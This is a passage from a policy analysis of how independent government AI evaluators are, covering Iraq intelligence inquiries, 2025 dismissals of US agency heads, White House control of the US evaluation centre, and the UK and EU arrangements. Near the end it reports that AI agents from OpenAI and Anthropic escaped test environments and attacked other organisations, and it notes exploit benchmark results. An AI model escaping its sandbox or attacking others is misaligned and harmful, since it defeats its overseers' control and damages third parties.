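Two official inquiries examined whether political pressure had caused the error. In 2004 the Senate intelligence committee reported no evidence that officials had tried to coerce analysts into changing their judgements on Iraqi weapons. It blamed groupthink, poor sources and a failure to question old assumptions. A commission appointed by President Bush agreed in 2005 that analysts had not altered their conclusions under pressure, though it thought they had worked in "an environment that did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom." Neither report covered how policymakers had used the intelligence. Three Democrats on the Senate committee objected to its finding on pressure. They cited the CIA's ombudsman for politicisation, who had told the committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than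 anything he had seen in 32 years.

Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' assessments of the Middle East at the time, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the inquiries had looked for the wrong kind of pressure. Analysts rarely admit to giving in to pressure, and officials seldom have to give an order. Analysts knew that the administration wanted a war and that a report supporting it would meet less resistance. Officials also steered the work through their questions. They asked repeatedly about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but Pillar said that no policymaker asked him for an assessment of post-invasion Iraq until a year into the war.

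The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders have most reason to apply such pressure once they have publicly committed to a controversial policy and face opponents who could block it, because an apparent consensus among intelligence agencies helps them win the argument. He points out that American assessments of Iraq became more certain as the administration developed its public case for war, even though the evidence had not improved to match. On his account, domestic politics matters more than where analysts sit within the government.

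Pillar has an obvious interest in blaming policymakers, since he shared responsibility for the agencies' work on Iraq. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war, such as France and Germany, also suspected that Iraq had banned weapons, which suggests that pressure was not the whole explanation. But his account is compatible with the inquiries' findings, since analysts can sincerely hold a mistaken belief and still examine it less carefully because their government finds it useful. A rule against ordering analysts to change their conclusions would not have prevented that, and the agencies later adopted new analytic standards to address the weak reasoning.

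The International Atomic Energy Agency did better on the nuclear question. After about three months of inspections, it told the UN Security Council in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. It was independent of Washington, but it also had inspectors in Iraq who could visit the sites and examine the tubes, so we can't tell from its success which advantage mattered more.

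### Three American bodies in 2025

The Iraq inquiries looked for subtle influence on official analysis. In 2025 the US government dismissed the heads of three bodies that produce such analysis, all of whom had little or no legal protection against dismissal.

The National Intelligence Council writes the joint estimates, including the one on Iraq. In April 2025 it judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's operations in the United States. President Trump had claimed the opposite when he invoked a wartime law to deport alleged members. According to emails reported by the *New York Times*, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had asked for the document to be revised so that it could not be "used against" her or the president. The council kept its main conclusion. In May, after the assessment became public, Gabbard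 dismissed the council's acting head, Michael Collins, and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, and officials accused the two of political bias against Trump but published no evidence of it. FBI analysts had disagreed with part of the assessment, so there were legitimate grounds to challenge it, but the dismissals did nothing to settle whether it was correct.

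Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, had a four-year term, but the law allows a president to end it early without giving a reason. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump dismissed her the same day, calling the numbers rigged and accusing her of inflating job growth before the 2024 election to help his opponent. His advisers complained, more reasonably, about the size of the revisions. The bureau revises its first estimates because many employers reply late, and falling response rates are a real problem for its surveys. But the accusation of rigging is hard to reconcile with the bureau's announcement in August 2024, before the election, that it had overstated employment by about 818,000 jobs. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed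 to the same job in his first term, said a commissioner has no way to rig the numbers. Career staff compile them before the commissioner sees them.

That procedure seems to have protected the bureau's figures even though the commissioner was dismissed before her term ended. A month after her dismissal, the bureau published another weak report, showing 22,000 new jobs in August and a revised loss of 13,000 in June.

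The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had weaker defences. In January 2025 the health department paused most external communications across its agencies, and the CDC's weekly journal, the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, missed an issue for the first time in more than 60 years. The department said its new leaders needed time to set up a process for reviewing and prioritising announcements. New administrations often want such a review, but applying it to a scientific journal delayed findings that doctors could have used. In August the White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office, saying she was not aligned with the president's agenda. She told senators that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had demanded that she approve vaccine recommendations in advance and dismiss scientists without cause. Kennedy denied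 asking for blanket approval and said she had told him she was not trustworthy.

In November the CDC changed its web page on vaccines and autism to cast doubt on its earlier statement that vaccines do not cause autism. Kennedy told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change himself. The department said the new text reflected "gold standard" science, but large studies in several countries have found no link. Of the three cases, this one gives the clearest evidence that political control made official information less accurate.

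The two other bodies kept publishing unwelcome findings until their leaders were dismissed, or even afterwards. The dismissals may still have done harm, because an analyst could drop a question or soften a sentence to avoid the same fate without outsiders being able to detect it. A legal limit on the reasons for dismissal did not prevent Commissioner Hanson's dismissal from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the example of the jobs figures suggests another protection, which is to give the head of the body as little control as possible over individual results.

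### Why AI warnings are harder to check

The accuracy of a budget forecast for next year becomes clear within a year or two. This helps fiscal councils, because everyone can eventually see whose forecast was closer. Such comparisons are probably also how councils change a government's behaviour, if Metz and colleagues are right that their influence works through reputation.

Some of an AI evaluator's findings are easy to check. If it reports that a model solved 35 of 100 tasks, another tester with the same access can repeat the test within weeks. But a warning that a model could help someone build a biological weapon is a forecast of what people would do with the model. If the government heeds the warning and the developer doesn't release the model, nobody learns whether the warning was right.

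Suppose an evaluator examines 50 models and warns against ten. The government blocks all ten, and one of the other 40 later causes serious harm. The public can see that the evaluator missed one dangerous model, but not how many of its ten warnings were false alarms, because those models were never released. An evaluator that cares about its record therefore has a reason to warn too often, like a finance ministry that protects itself with gloomy forecasts. Developers and ministers who dislike delays push it to warn less, and without outcomes for the blocked models, it is hard to know whether it warns too often or too rarely.

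The Iraq estimate was tested only because the United States invaded. If the government had contained Iraq instead, the agencies might have gone on believing in the weapons for years. An AI evaluator whose warnings always stopped a release could likewise go for years without learning that some were wrong. Some AI warnings will be tested later, when another developer releases a model of similar ability. That evidence is imperfect, because by then the second model may have better safeguards and the people it might harm may have better defences.

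## What happened when the White House took closer control of the US evaluation centre?

Over 2025 and 2026, the White House gained more control over the US evaluation centre's leadership and publications, and probably over its daily management. Official documents and named spokespeople establish part of this history, but much of the rest comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have been competing for control of AI testing when they spoke to reporters.

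### The 2025 mandate

When Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, the administration also shifted the institute's focus from "safety" towards "innovation", according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The mandate NIST now publishes makes the centre industry's main point of contact in the government. Under it, the centre helps companies write voluntary standards, makes testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It is also meant to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of international standards.

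Testers are useful at standards meetings because they know what can be measured reliably, and a government may fairly object to badly designed foreign rules. But the mandate has no rule for what staff should do when this work conflicts with testing. A director who learned of a serious fault in an American model could cite one part of the mandate for publishing the fault and another for withholding it.

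The mandate also includes a search for backdoors and other covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, but no matching search of American ones. The centre might still find such behaviour in an American model during its general national-security tests. Its conflict of duties is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's was, because the centre neither licenses models nor pays for their development.

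### The removal of Burns and a withdrawn announcement

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre. He lasted only days, and accounts of his removal differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. A department official thanked him and said the department had decided to go in another direction. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in to remove him. The *Wall Street Journal*, in a story that Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited people familiar with the matter who said the White House had abruptly asked him to resign.

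In Commerce's account, the department changed its mind about its own appointee. More outlets support the other account, that the White House overruled the department, but they may have relied on the same few people.

Some officials thought Burns's removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. His past job at Anthropic was a legitimate concern, because he would have had to judge the company's models. But the department presumably knew about that job when it chose him, and he could have stayed out of those tests. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

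On 5 May the centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which added to older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The announcement disappeared from the department's website later that month. The *Journal*'s sources said White House officials had told the centre to take it down while they finished an executive order. The department gave no public explanation, and there is no sign that the agreements ended.

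### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave three departments 60 days to design a new testing process: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA).

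The process begins with classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Officials set a threshold, and the director of the NSA decides whether a model meets it and is therefore a "covered frontier model". Developers can request this decision while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The process is voluntary, and under the order's terms, this part cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

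The order does not name the evaluation centre. The three departments must consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, when they design the process. But the list of officials the NSA director consults about a particular model does not include anyone from Commerce or NIST. The country's main public tester of AI models therefore has no guaranteed part in deciding which ones are dangerous enough to count.

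An earlier draft of the order, from May, was even less favourable to the centre. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, compares it with the signed version. Before signing, the White House added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted and cut the maximum access period from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

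The administration justified the order by arguing that more capable models create security problems that several agencies and the private sector have to tackle together. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contrasts this joint approach with what it calls the Biden administration's top-down regulation. The NSA also knows far more about real cyberattacks than a civilian measurement agency, and it can build tests from intelligence it could never publish.

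Secrecy has another advantage, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. But an evaluator can keep its questions secret and still publish the scores, as Scale AI did with its chemistry test, DualChem. Classifying the whole process makes it much harder for outsiders to check the results. The order does let officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

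The order's classified tests cover only cyberattacks, so biological and chemical risks stay with the centre. But the centre also works on cybersecurity, and some officials complained to the *Journal* that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The NSA could run classified tests and the centre unclassified ones, but the order does not explain how their work would fit together.

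The White House has not published its testing framework. An official said the framework was complete by the deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House wouldn't say what it contained or when companies would start using it. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said only participating companies would see the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

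Even the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that dislikes regulation, complained that outsiders would not know which companies the framework covered, what criteria it used or who the trusted partners were. A company left out of the briefings would have trouble deciding whether to join. The centre has some role in the framework, but the public can't tell whether it runs the tests, advises on them or only receives the results.

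### How the government restricted Mythos and Fable

The Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in mid-June. The newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* says the controls limited access to citizens. This is possible because American law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, presumably because it could not check every user's citizenship. The article places the restriction one day before the release of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which would make the date of the restriction 15 June, but the exact day is uncertain.

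Despite the centre's apparent tests and Fall's reported briefing, the names that Transformer repeats from a Politico report on the White House's first response to Mythos don't include Fall or anyone else from the centre or NIST. They were:

- Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director
- Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary
- Lutnick, the commerce secretary
- Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls
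- three White House aides, Will Scharf, Richard Walters and Walker Barrett.

Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Before those meetings, according to this account, senior officials had begun discussing what to do, although they may already have had the centre's test results.

The effort to restore access was also political. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening the models. Ryan Baasch, of the National Economic Council, pushed for terms friendlier to industry. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Wiles did not usually deal with daily AI policy but took seriously Bessent's concern about what Mythos could do to the financial sector.

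Bessent's concern was about the model's abilities, so technical evidence clearly had some influence, but he could have got that evidence from Anthropic, the banks or the intelligence agencies. Transformer judged that the centre's own tests had little influence, and no public document confirms or refutes this. The government had also not finished the process that might have given tests a fixed role. The restriction came about two weeks after the executive order and more than six weeks before the classified tests and threshold were due.

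Transformer finds the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the administration delayed and then approved with little involvement from the centre. It also says that the developers' published documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities found by the British AISI and none found by the American centre. This suggests that the American centre found fewer, but it may have reported some privately, and a developer might leave sensitive ones out of a public document.

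The restriction also made the voluntary testing framework look less voluntary. The order had ruled out using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence, but the government then used a different law to block foreign access to two models. Developers now know that the department housing the evaluation centre can restrict their models. Some may share a model early to avoid a surprise, while others may worry that a bad test result will lead to export controls.

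### Did the centre stop publishing?

In the week after the order, people familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that Cairncross and other officials had instructed the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. The centre would continue its internal testing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the administration was working closely together. As quoted, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

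The centre's supporters included people whom the administration might have been expected to please. OpenAI wanted it to have more resources and responsibilities. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, argued in *CAISI Letter* (2026) that more of its research would make the American AI industry more competitive, and sent copies to the director of the NSA and the White House chief of staff. David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, was more worried that an overzealous testing process, whoever ran it, could slow the release of new models.

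The assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is hard to reconcile with a complete halt. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre completed the assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, about five weeks after the reported instruction to stop.

The most likely explanation is that the halt had an exception for a Chinese model. Comparing American systems with Chinese ones is part of the centre's mandate, and an American administration would readily welcome a report that the Chinese model lags behind. It is less likely that the halt had ended by mid-July, because members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped releasing its reports, and in late November its home page still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news item. No public document sets out the terms of the instruction, so neither explanation is certain.

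The centre's focus on Chinese models also predates the halt. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models around the end of September 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers another Chinese model it tested that November. The centre published such assessments only occasionally, so a four-month gap would be only weak evidence of a lasting restriction by itself. The gap, the *Journal*'s account and the questions from Congress together make such a restriction probable.

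The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also contains information about American models, most of it in charts and an appendix. In one of its tests, ExploitBench, models try to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Anthropic's restricted model, scored 57.2 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. The margins of error are about one point, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is much too large to be due to chance.

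On a separate set of hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 per cent and Mythos Preview 65.6. Each score has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the gap could easily be chance. The scores suggest that Mythos Preview stood out at building attacks from known flaws but not at every kind of hacking. The results would have helped anyone judging the June decision, but the centre published them a month later, in a report about a different company's model.

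These figures also show that the centre still had good access to American models. It tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do.

Nothing in the report suggests that anyone slanted it to make the Chinese model look bad. The centre said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with public weights when it was released, and found it harder to hijack than comparable Chinese models. It used Z.ai's own instructions for the mathematics tests, and scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without them. It also reproduced two of the company's published results to check its set-up. However, it disputed Z.ai's claim that the model came close to Opus 4.8 at coding. Part of its evidence was a private test that outsiders can't repeat, although GLM-5.2 also scored lower on a public one.

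The halt may have been meant to keep useful information from attackers. That would be a fair concern about models with serious cyber capabilities, but the GLM-5.2 report weakens this explanation. It disclosed that a model anyone could download had never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building software attacks. A general policy of withholding such information would have covered that finding too. Perhaps officials thought warning potential users was worth the risk, but the same argument would apply to many American models.

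Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through other organisations. Scale AI tested roughly 30 models with DualChem before publishing it in late October. According to FedScoop, the models usually answered a question even when they recognised that the answer could be used for harm. This is a useful finding about safeguards, but it came from a private partner, and the centre may not have been free to publish the same results itself.

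### From Fall's resignation to the Super Intelligence Force

Fall resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to Axios on 20 July (*Scoop*, 2026), and a spokesperson told The Daily Signal that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as the centre's acting director (*SCOOP*, 2026). The department gave no reason. It promised to name a permanent director in the coming weeks (The National CIO Review, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*), but the post was still vacant in November. Fall may have left because of the halt, his small role in the June decisions or personal reasons, but no public evidence favours one explanation over the others.

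On 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and keep the United States in the lead (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the government's personnel office (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). The force reports to the president and his chief of staff. None of its four leaders comes from Commerce or NIST, so the centre has no direct representative among them.

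A week later, the news site The Information reported that the administration would move three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House, according to a Reuters story of 12 October carried by CNA. The officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. The source was a White House official, who attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

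A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with him about six months earlier. That would have been around April, when Burns arrived and left. If so, the White House was already helping to manage the centre before the June order, with the commerce secretary's consent.

On 8 November the Associated Press described an informal reporting line to the White House, in a story carried by La Nación. This may well be the same arrangement, although the AP did not name the office or give a number of staff. One report relied on a White House official and the other on two former government officials, and their different positions make a closer reporting line more credible. Neither report establishes who can now approve or change the centre's work.

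On 19 November the White House replaced Cairncross, one of the two officials in the October plan, with Kirsten Davies, previously the Defense Department's chief information officer. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* links the change to a series of failures at banks, airlines and federal agencies. Republic World's *White House Appoints Kirsten Davies as Acting Cyber Chief* reports that she will serve only as acting chief, since the permanent post needs Senate confirmation. Wiles had also left by then, and the new chief of staff, Stephen Miller, handled Cairncross's replacement. The centre may have lost any influence it had gained through Cairncross or Wiles.

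### Politicisation or better coordination?

Critics told the AP that closer White House control could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that called for secrecy and executive discretion. He said this approach pushed aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

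Defenders of the new arrangement expect the centre to become more prominent and perhaps better funded. Their argument has some force, because the centre had little influence over Mythos and Fable while it was in a measurement agency, at a distance from the president's advisers. Staff who report to the White House might at least be included in discussions of the next such case. Britain is also moving its AISI closer to the prime minister, and few people would call that move alone politicisation.

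The complaint about poor coordination is also believable. The departments competed over testing, and the government announced agreements with three companies, then withdrew the announcement within weeks. But the White House caused some of the confusion by ordering the withdrawal and by giving other agencies work that overlapped with the centre's. Moving three people would not settle who is responsible for which tests.

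The centre had not received the extra money by November, and Congress would have to approve it. It is equally hard to confirm that the centre became more prominent, because no public account of a later decision shows that its tests changed the outcome.

The critics have stronger evidence of muted findings than of altered ones. The centre has published very little since June, and leaving a finding unpublished mutes it. No public source reports that an official changed a score or rewrote a conclusion, but this is only mildly reassuring because outsiders can't compare an unpublished report with an earlier draft. Leaked emails revealed the request to change the Venezuelan gang assessment, and nothing similar has emerged about the centre.

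### The centre on the five dimensions of separation

The ratings below are judgements about the centre's position in late November 2026.

| Dimension | Position | Strength of the evidence | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Formally in NIST and the Commerce Department, with some staff reportedly answering to the White House | Formal position documented; reporting line from unnamed officials | Weak |
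| Leadership | No permanent director since July; one appointee removed within days | Vacancy confirmed; accounts of the removal conflict | Very weak |
| Money | Congress provides about $10 million a year | Documented | Moderate |
| Agenda | The commerce secretary's directives shape testing agreements, and the NSA director decides which models are covered by the June order | Documented | Weak |
| Publication | One known model assessment since the reported halt | Gap visible on the website; instruction to stop from unnamed officials | Very weak |

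Funding gets the best rating for independence because the White House does not control the appropriation alone, but the sum is too small to give the centre much independence in practice. The agenda was never very independent of policymakers, because Lutnick set the mandate in 2025. The centre clearly became less independent in its publication and leadership in 2026, and probably in its location too.

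The White House could make these changes without asking Congress, because no law fixed the centre's duties, protected its director or required it to publish. Bills now before Congress would put some of its duties into law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may help the bills or at least bring more scrutiny. They have already accused the administration of being slow to explain the recent outages and too deferential to technology companies.

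## How do the United Kingdom and the European Union arrange it?

Like the American centre, Britain's AISI has no statute to protect it, but it publishes findings, and developers have changed their models in response. The European Union instead gave its AI Office detailed legal powers and a panel of outside experts to advise it.

### The British institute

The UK government's founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is "not a regulator" and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The institute also doesn't label any system "safe", because its tests may miss some of what a model can do. The technology department kept two policy jobs from the institute's predecessor: finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. This formally separated testing from promotion, but the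 same minister remained in charge of both.

Ministers used that control in February 2025, when Peter Kyle renamed the institute and the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The founding document had listed harm to society, including bias and discrimination, as one of four priorities, along with misuse, weak safeguards and loss of human control. The government also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. A small staff may well do more good by concentrating on the gravest dangers, but Parliament had no vote on the change, and a later minister could drop work on biological weapons in the same way.

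AISI can't require companies to share their models, so it has to be useful to them. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to give it access before deployment, according to an article from CEPA, a Washington think tank. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that CEPA says would have let users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed them all before the release. The article's author holds a Google policy fellowship, and the description may be too dramatic, since someone who gets past a safeguard still needs materials and laboratory skill. Even so, AISI clearly got a model changed without any power to block it.

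It was also a fairly easy case, because fixing a flaw before release is usually little trouble for a developer compared with the embarrassment of leaving it in. The fixes to GPT-5 don't show what a company would do if AISI found a danger that took six months to remove. AISI's access to models has also been uncertain. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee expressed concern at suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test models before release, and asked the government to name any that had refused.

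AISI can publish quickly. CEPA reports that within a week of Anthropic deciding Mythos was too dangerous to release, the institute published an evaluation in which it warned that the model could hack into critical infrastructure previously thought secure. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, so others can reuse its methods. But no statute requires it to publish. In 2023 the government promised only that the institute would share its findings "appropriately", which gives it wide discretion to withhold them.

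Inside government, AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks. The centre can use findings about a model's hacking ability to tell hospitals or power companies what to prepare for, even if nobody can stop the model's release. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025.

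Jade Leung's second post is as AI adviser to the Prime Minister, to whom the institute therefore has direct access. She can presumably explain an uncertain result much better than an official who has only read the summary. But she also helps lead the body whose results she advises on, and she will know which ones would be awkward for the Prime Minister. There is no public evidence that this has affected AISI's work, but outsiders would struggle to detect it if it had.

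The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, recently described AISI's work as "world-leading", according to CEPA. The work could be excellent even if the voluntary arrangement behind it were fragile.

Labour promised before the 2024 election to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but by September 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do so. That month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A bill could give AISI fixed duties, a right to test models and some protection for its director. Making AISI itself the regulator would be riskier, because developers now share models partly to get expert advice, and they would then be giving evidence to an enforcer.

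### The EU AI Office

The EU separated the scientists who assess food risks from the officials who manage them, but it gave both jobs to the Commission for general-purpose AI. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office normally begins with a formal request for information, and a developer that gives a misleading answer risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the office can then evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

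Before August, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. By May 2026 it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos but still had no access to the model, which AISI had already tested, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A spokesman avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for access. OpenAI had offered it a different model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the spokesman couldn't yet say which officials would use it or give details of how they would secure it. A developer might reasonably want those answers before sharing a model that is good at hacking.

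The Commission used its new powers within a month. At the end of August it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data.

On 6 November the European Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A power to demand information is of limited use when the developer doesn't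 have that information.

The Commission learned some things without needing its new powers. Officials said both companies had briefed them on incidents before these became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). At the time, the Commission could not yet fine anyone for staying silent.

The Commission has less of a record as a tester. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission said in September it was building its own secure test environments, but its public statements on the escaped agents describe only requests for information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three campaign groups and several researchers urged EU leaders in November to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including their evaluation results. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on what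 developers declare about themselves.

Some lawyers also argue that the AI Act covers only models on the market, not those still being tested. A Commission official replied that the law applies once a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market, as in the attack on the software platform Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Even on the official's reading, the Commission would not apply the rules during ordinary testing, the stage at which AISI had its clearest success, the repair of GPT-5.

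The Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. This could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. It also shows the danger of combining testing and enforcement. If the Commission's testers find a serious fault in an American model, the Commission must either act and risk a trade dispute or explain why it hasn't acted. Officials who want to avoid that choice have a reason to delay the test or soften the result. But combining the two also means the Commission can't dismiss a finding as another agency's responsibility.

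### The scientific panel

The AI Act's main safeguard against this danger is a panel of independent experts who advise the AI Office and can warn it about a model. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 after an open call, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms.

Member states had to approve the panel's rules, and they insisted on national quotas. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or its close partners in the European Economic Area, and every country in that group gets a seat if it has a suitable applicant. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, worried that small countries might not have enough specialists, and wanted the panel to include people who had tested frontier models independently of the companies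 that build them. The European Commission's membership list suggests that the panel has at least some of them. It includes academics such as Yoshua Bengio, as well as Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

Such people bring their own conflicts of interest. Members cannot work for a developer, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. But developers also give outside testers early access to models, and the rule does not clearly cover a member whose employer depends on that access. Members must at least publicly declare their interests. Another member, Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. His position resembles Leung's in Britain, because he belongs to both the panel and the office it may need to warn.

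The panel's strongest tool is a formal warning called a qualified alert. Members can issue one if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it is powerful enough to fall under the stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A majority of the members must agree, which means 31 votes on a full panel. After receiving a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or order corrective measures. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert.

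The Commission therefore has to consider a warning but doesn't have to accept it. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a developer's documents, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. The public may not learn of a disagreement, because the Commission can withhold the panel's opinions to protect business secrets or the EU's "strategic interests".

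The panel's limited access to evidence is probably a bigger problem. Members can't compel a developer to give them documents. The member leading a task can ask the AI Office for them only with the support of a third of the panel. Only that member and the colleagues assigned to the task, normally two, may read the documents, so the other members might have to vote on an alert without seeing the confidential evidence for it. The Commission pays members for work that the AI Office requests, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

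So far the panel has mostly helped the office. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, then contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. AISI's experts can ask a company similar questions, but the company has no legal duty to answer.

### Separation in Britain and the EU

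The ratings below are judgements about the position in early December 2026, on the same scale as those for the American centre.

| Dimension | UK AISI | EU AI Office | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Weak: a government body, with a move to the Prime Minister's office announced | Very weak: part of the institution that enforces the law | Moderate: outside experts, but the AI Office helps run the secretariat |
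| Leadership | Weak: no statute protects the director | Weak: led by Commission officials | Moderate: fixed terms and stated grounds for dismissal, but the Commission controls renewal |
| Money | Weak: ministers can move funds during the year | Weak: depends on the Commission's budget | Weak: no pay for alerts on its own initiative |
| Agenda | Weak: ministers set the mandate and developers control access | Moderate: the law defines the duties, and the Commission chooses its cases | Strong for alerts, weaker for other work |
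| Publication | Moderate: publishes important findings without a legal duty to do so | Weak: the Commission largely decides | Moderate: opinions are public, with broad exceptions |

AISI has a better publication record than the American centre, but it owes much of that to the restraint of British ministers, and a future government might show less. The EU's law at least makes it harder to abolish the evaluator's role or quietly change it.

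### Where British influence comes from

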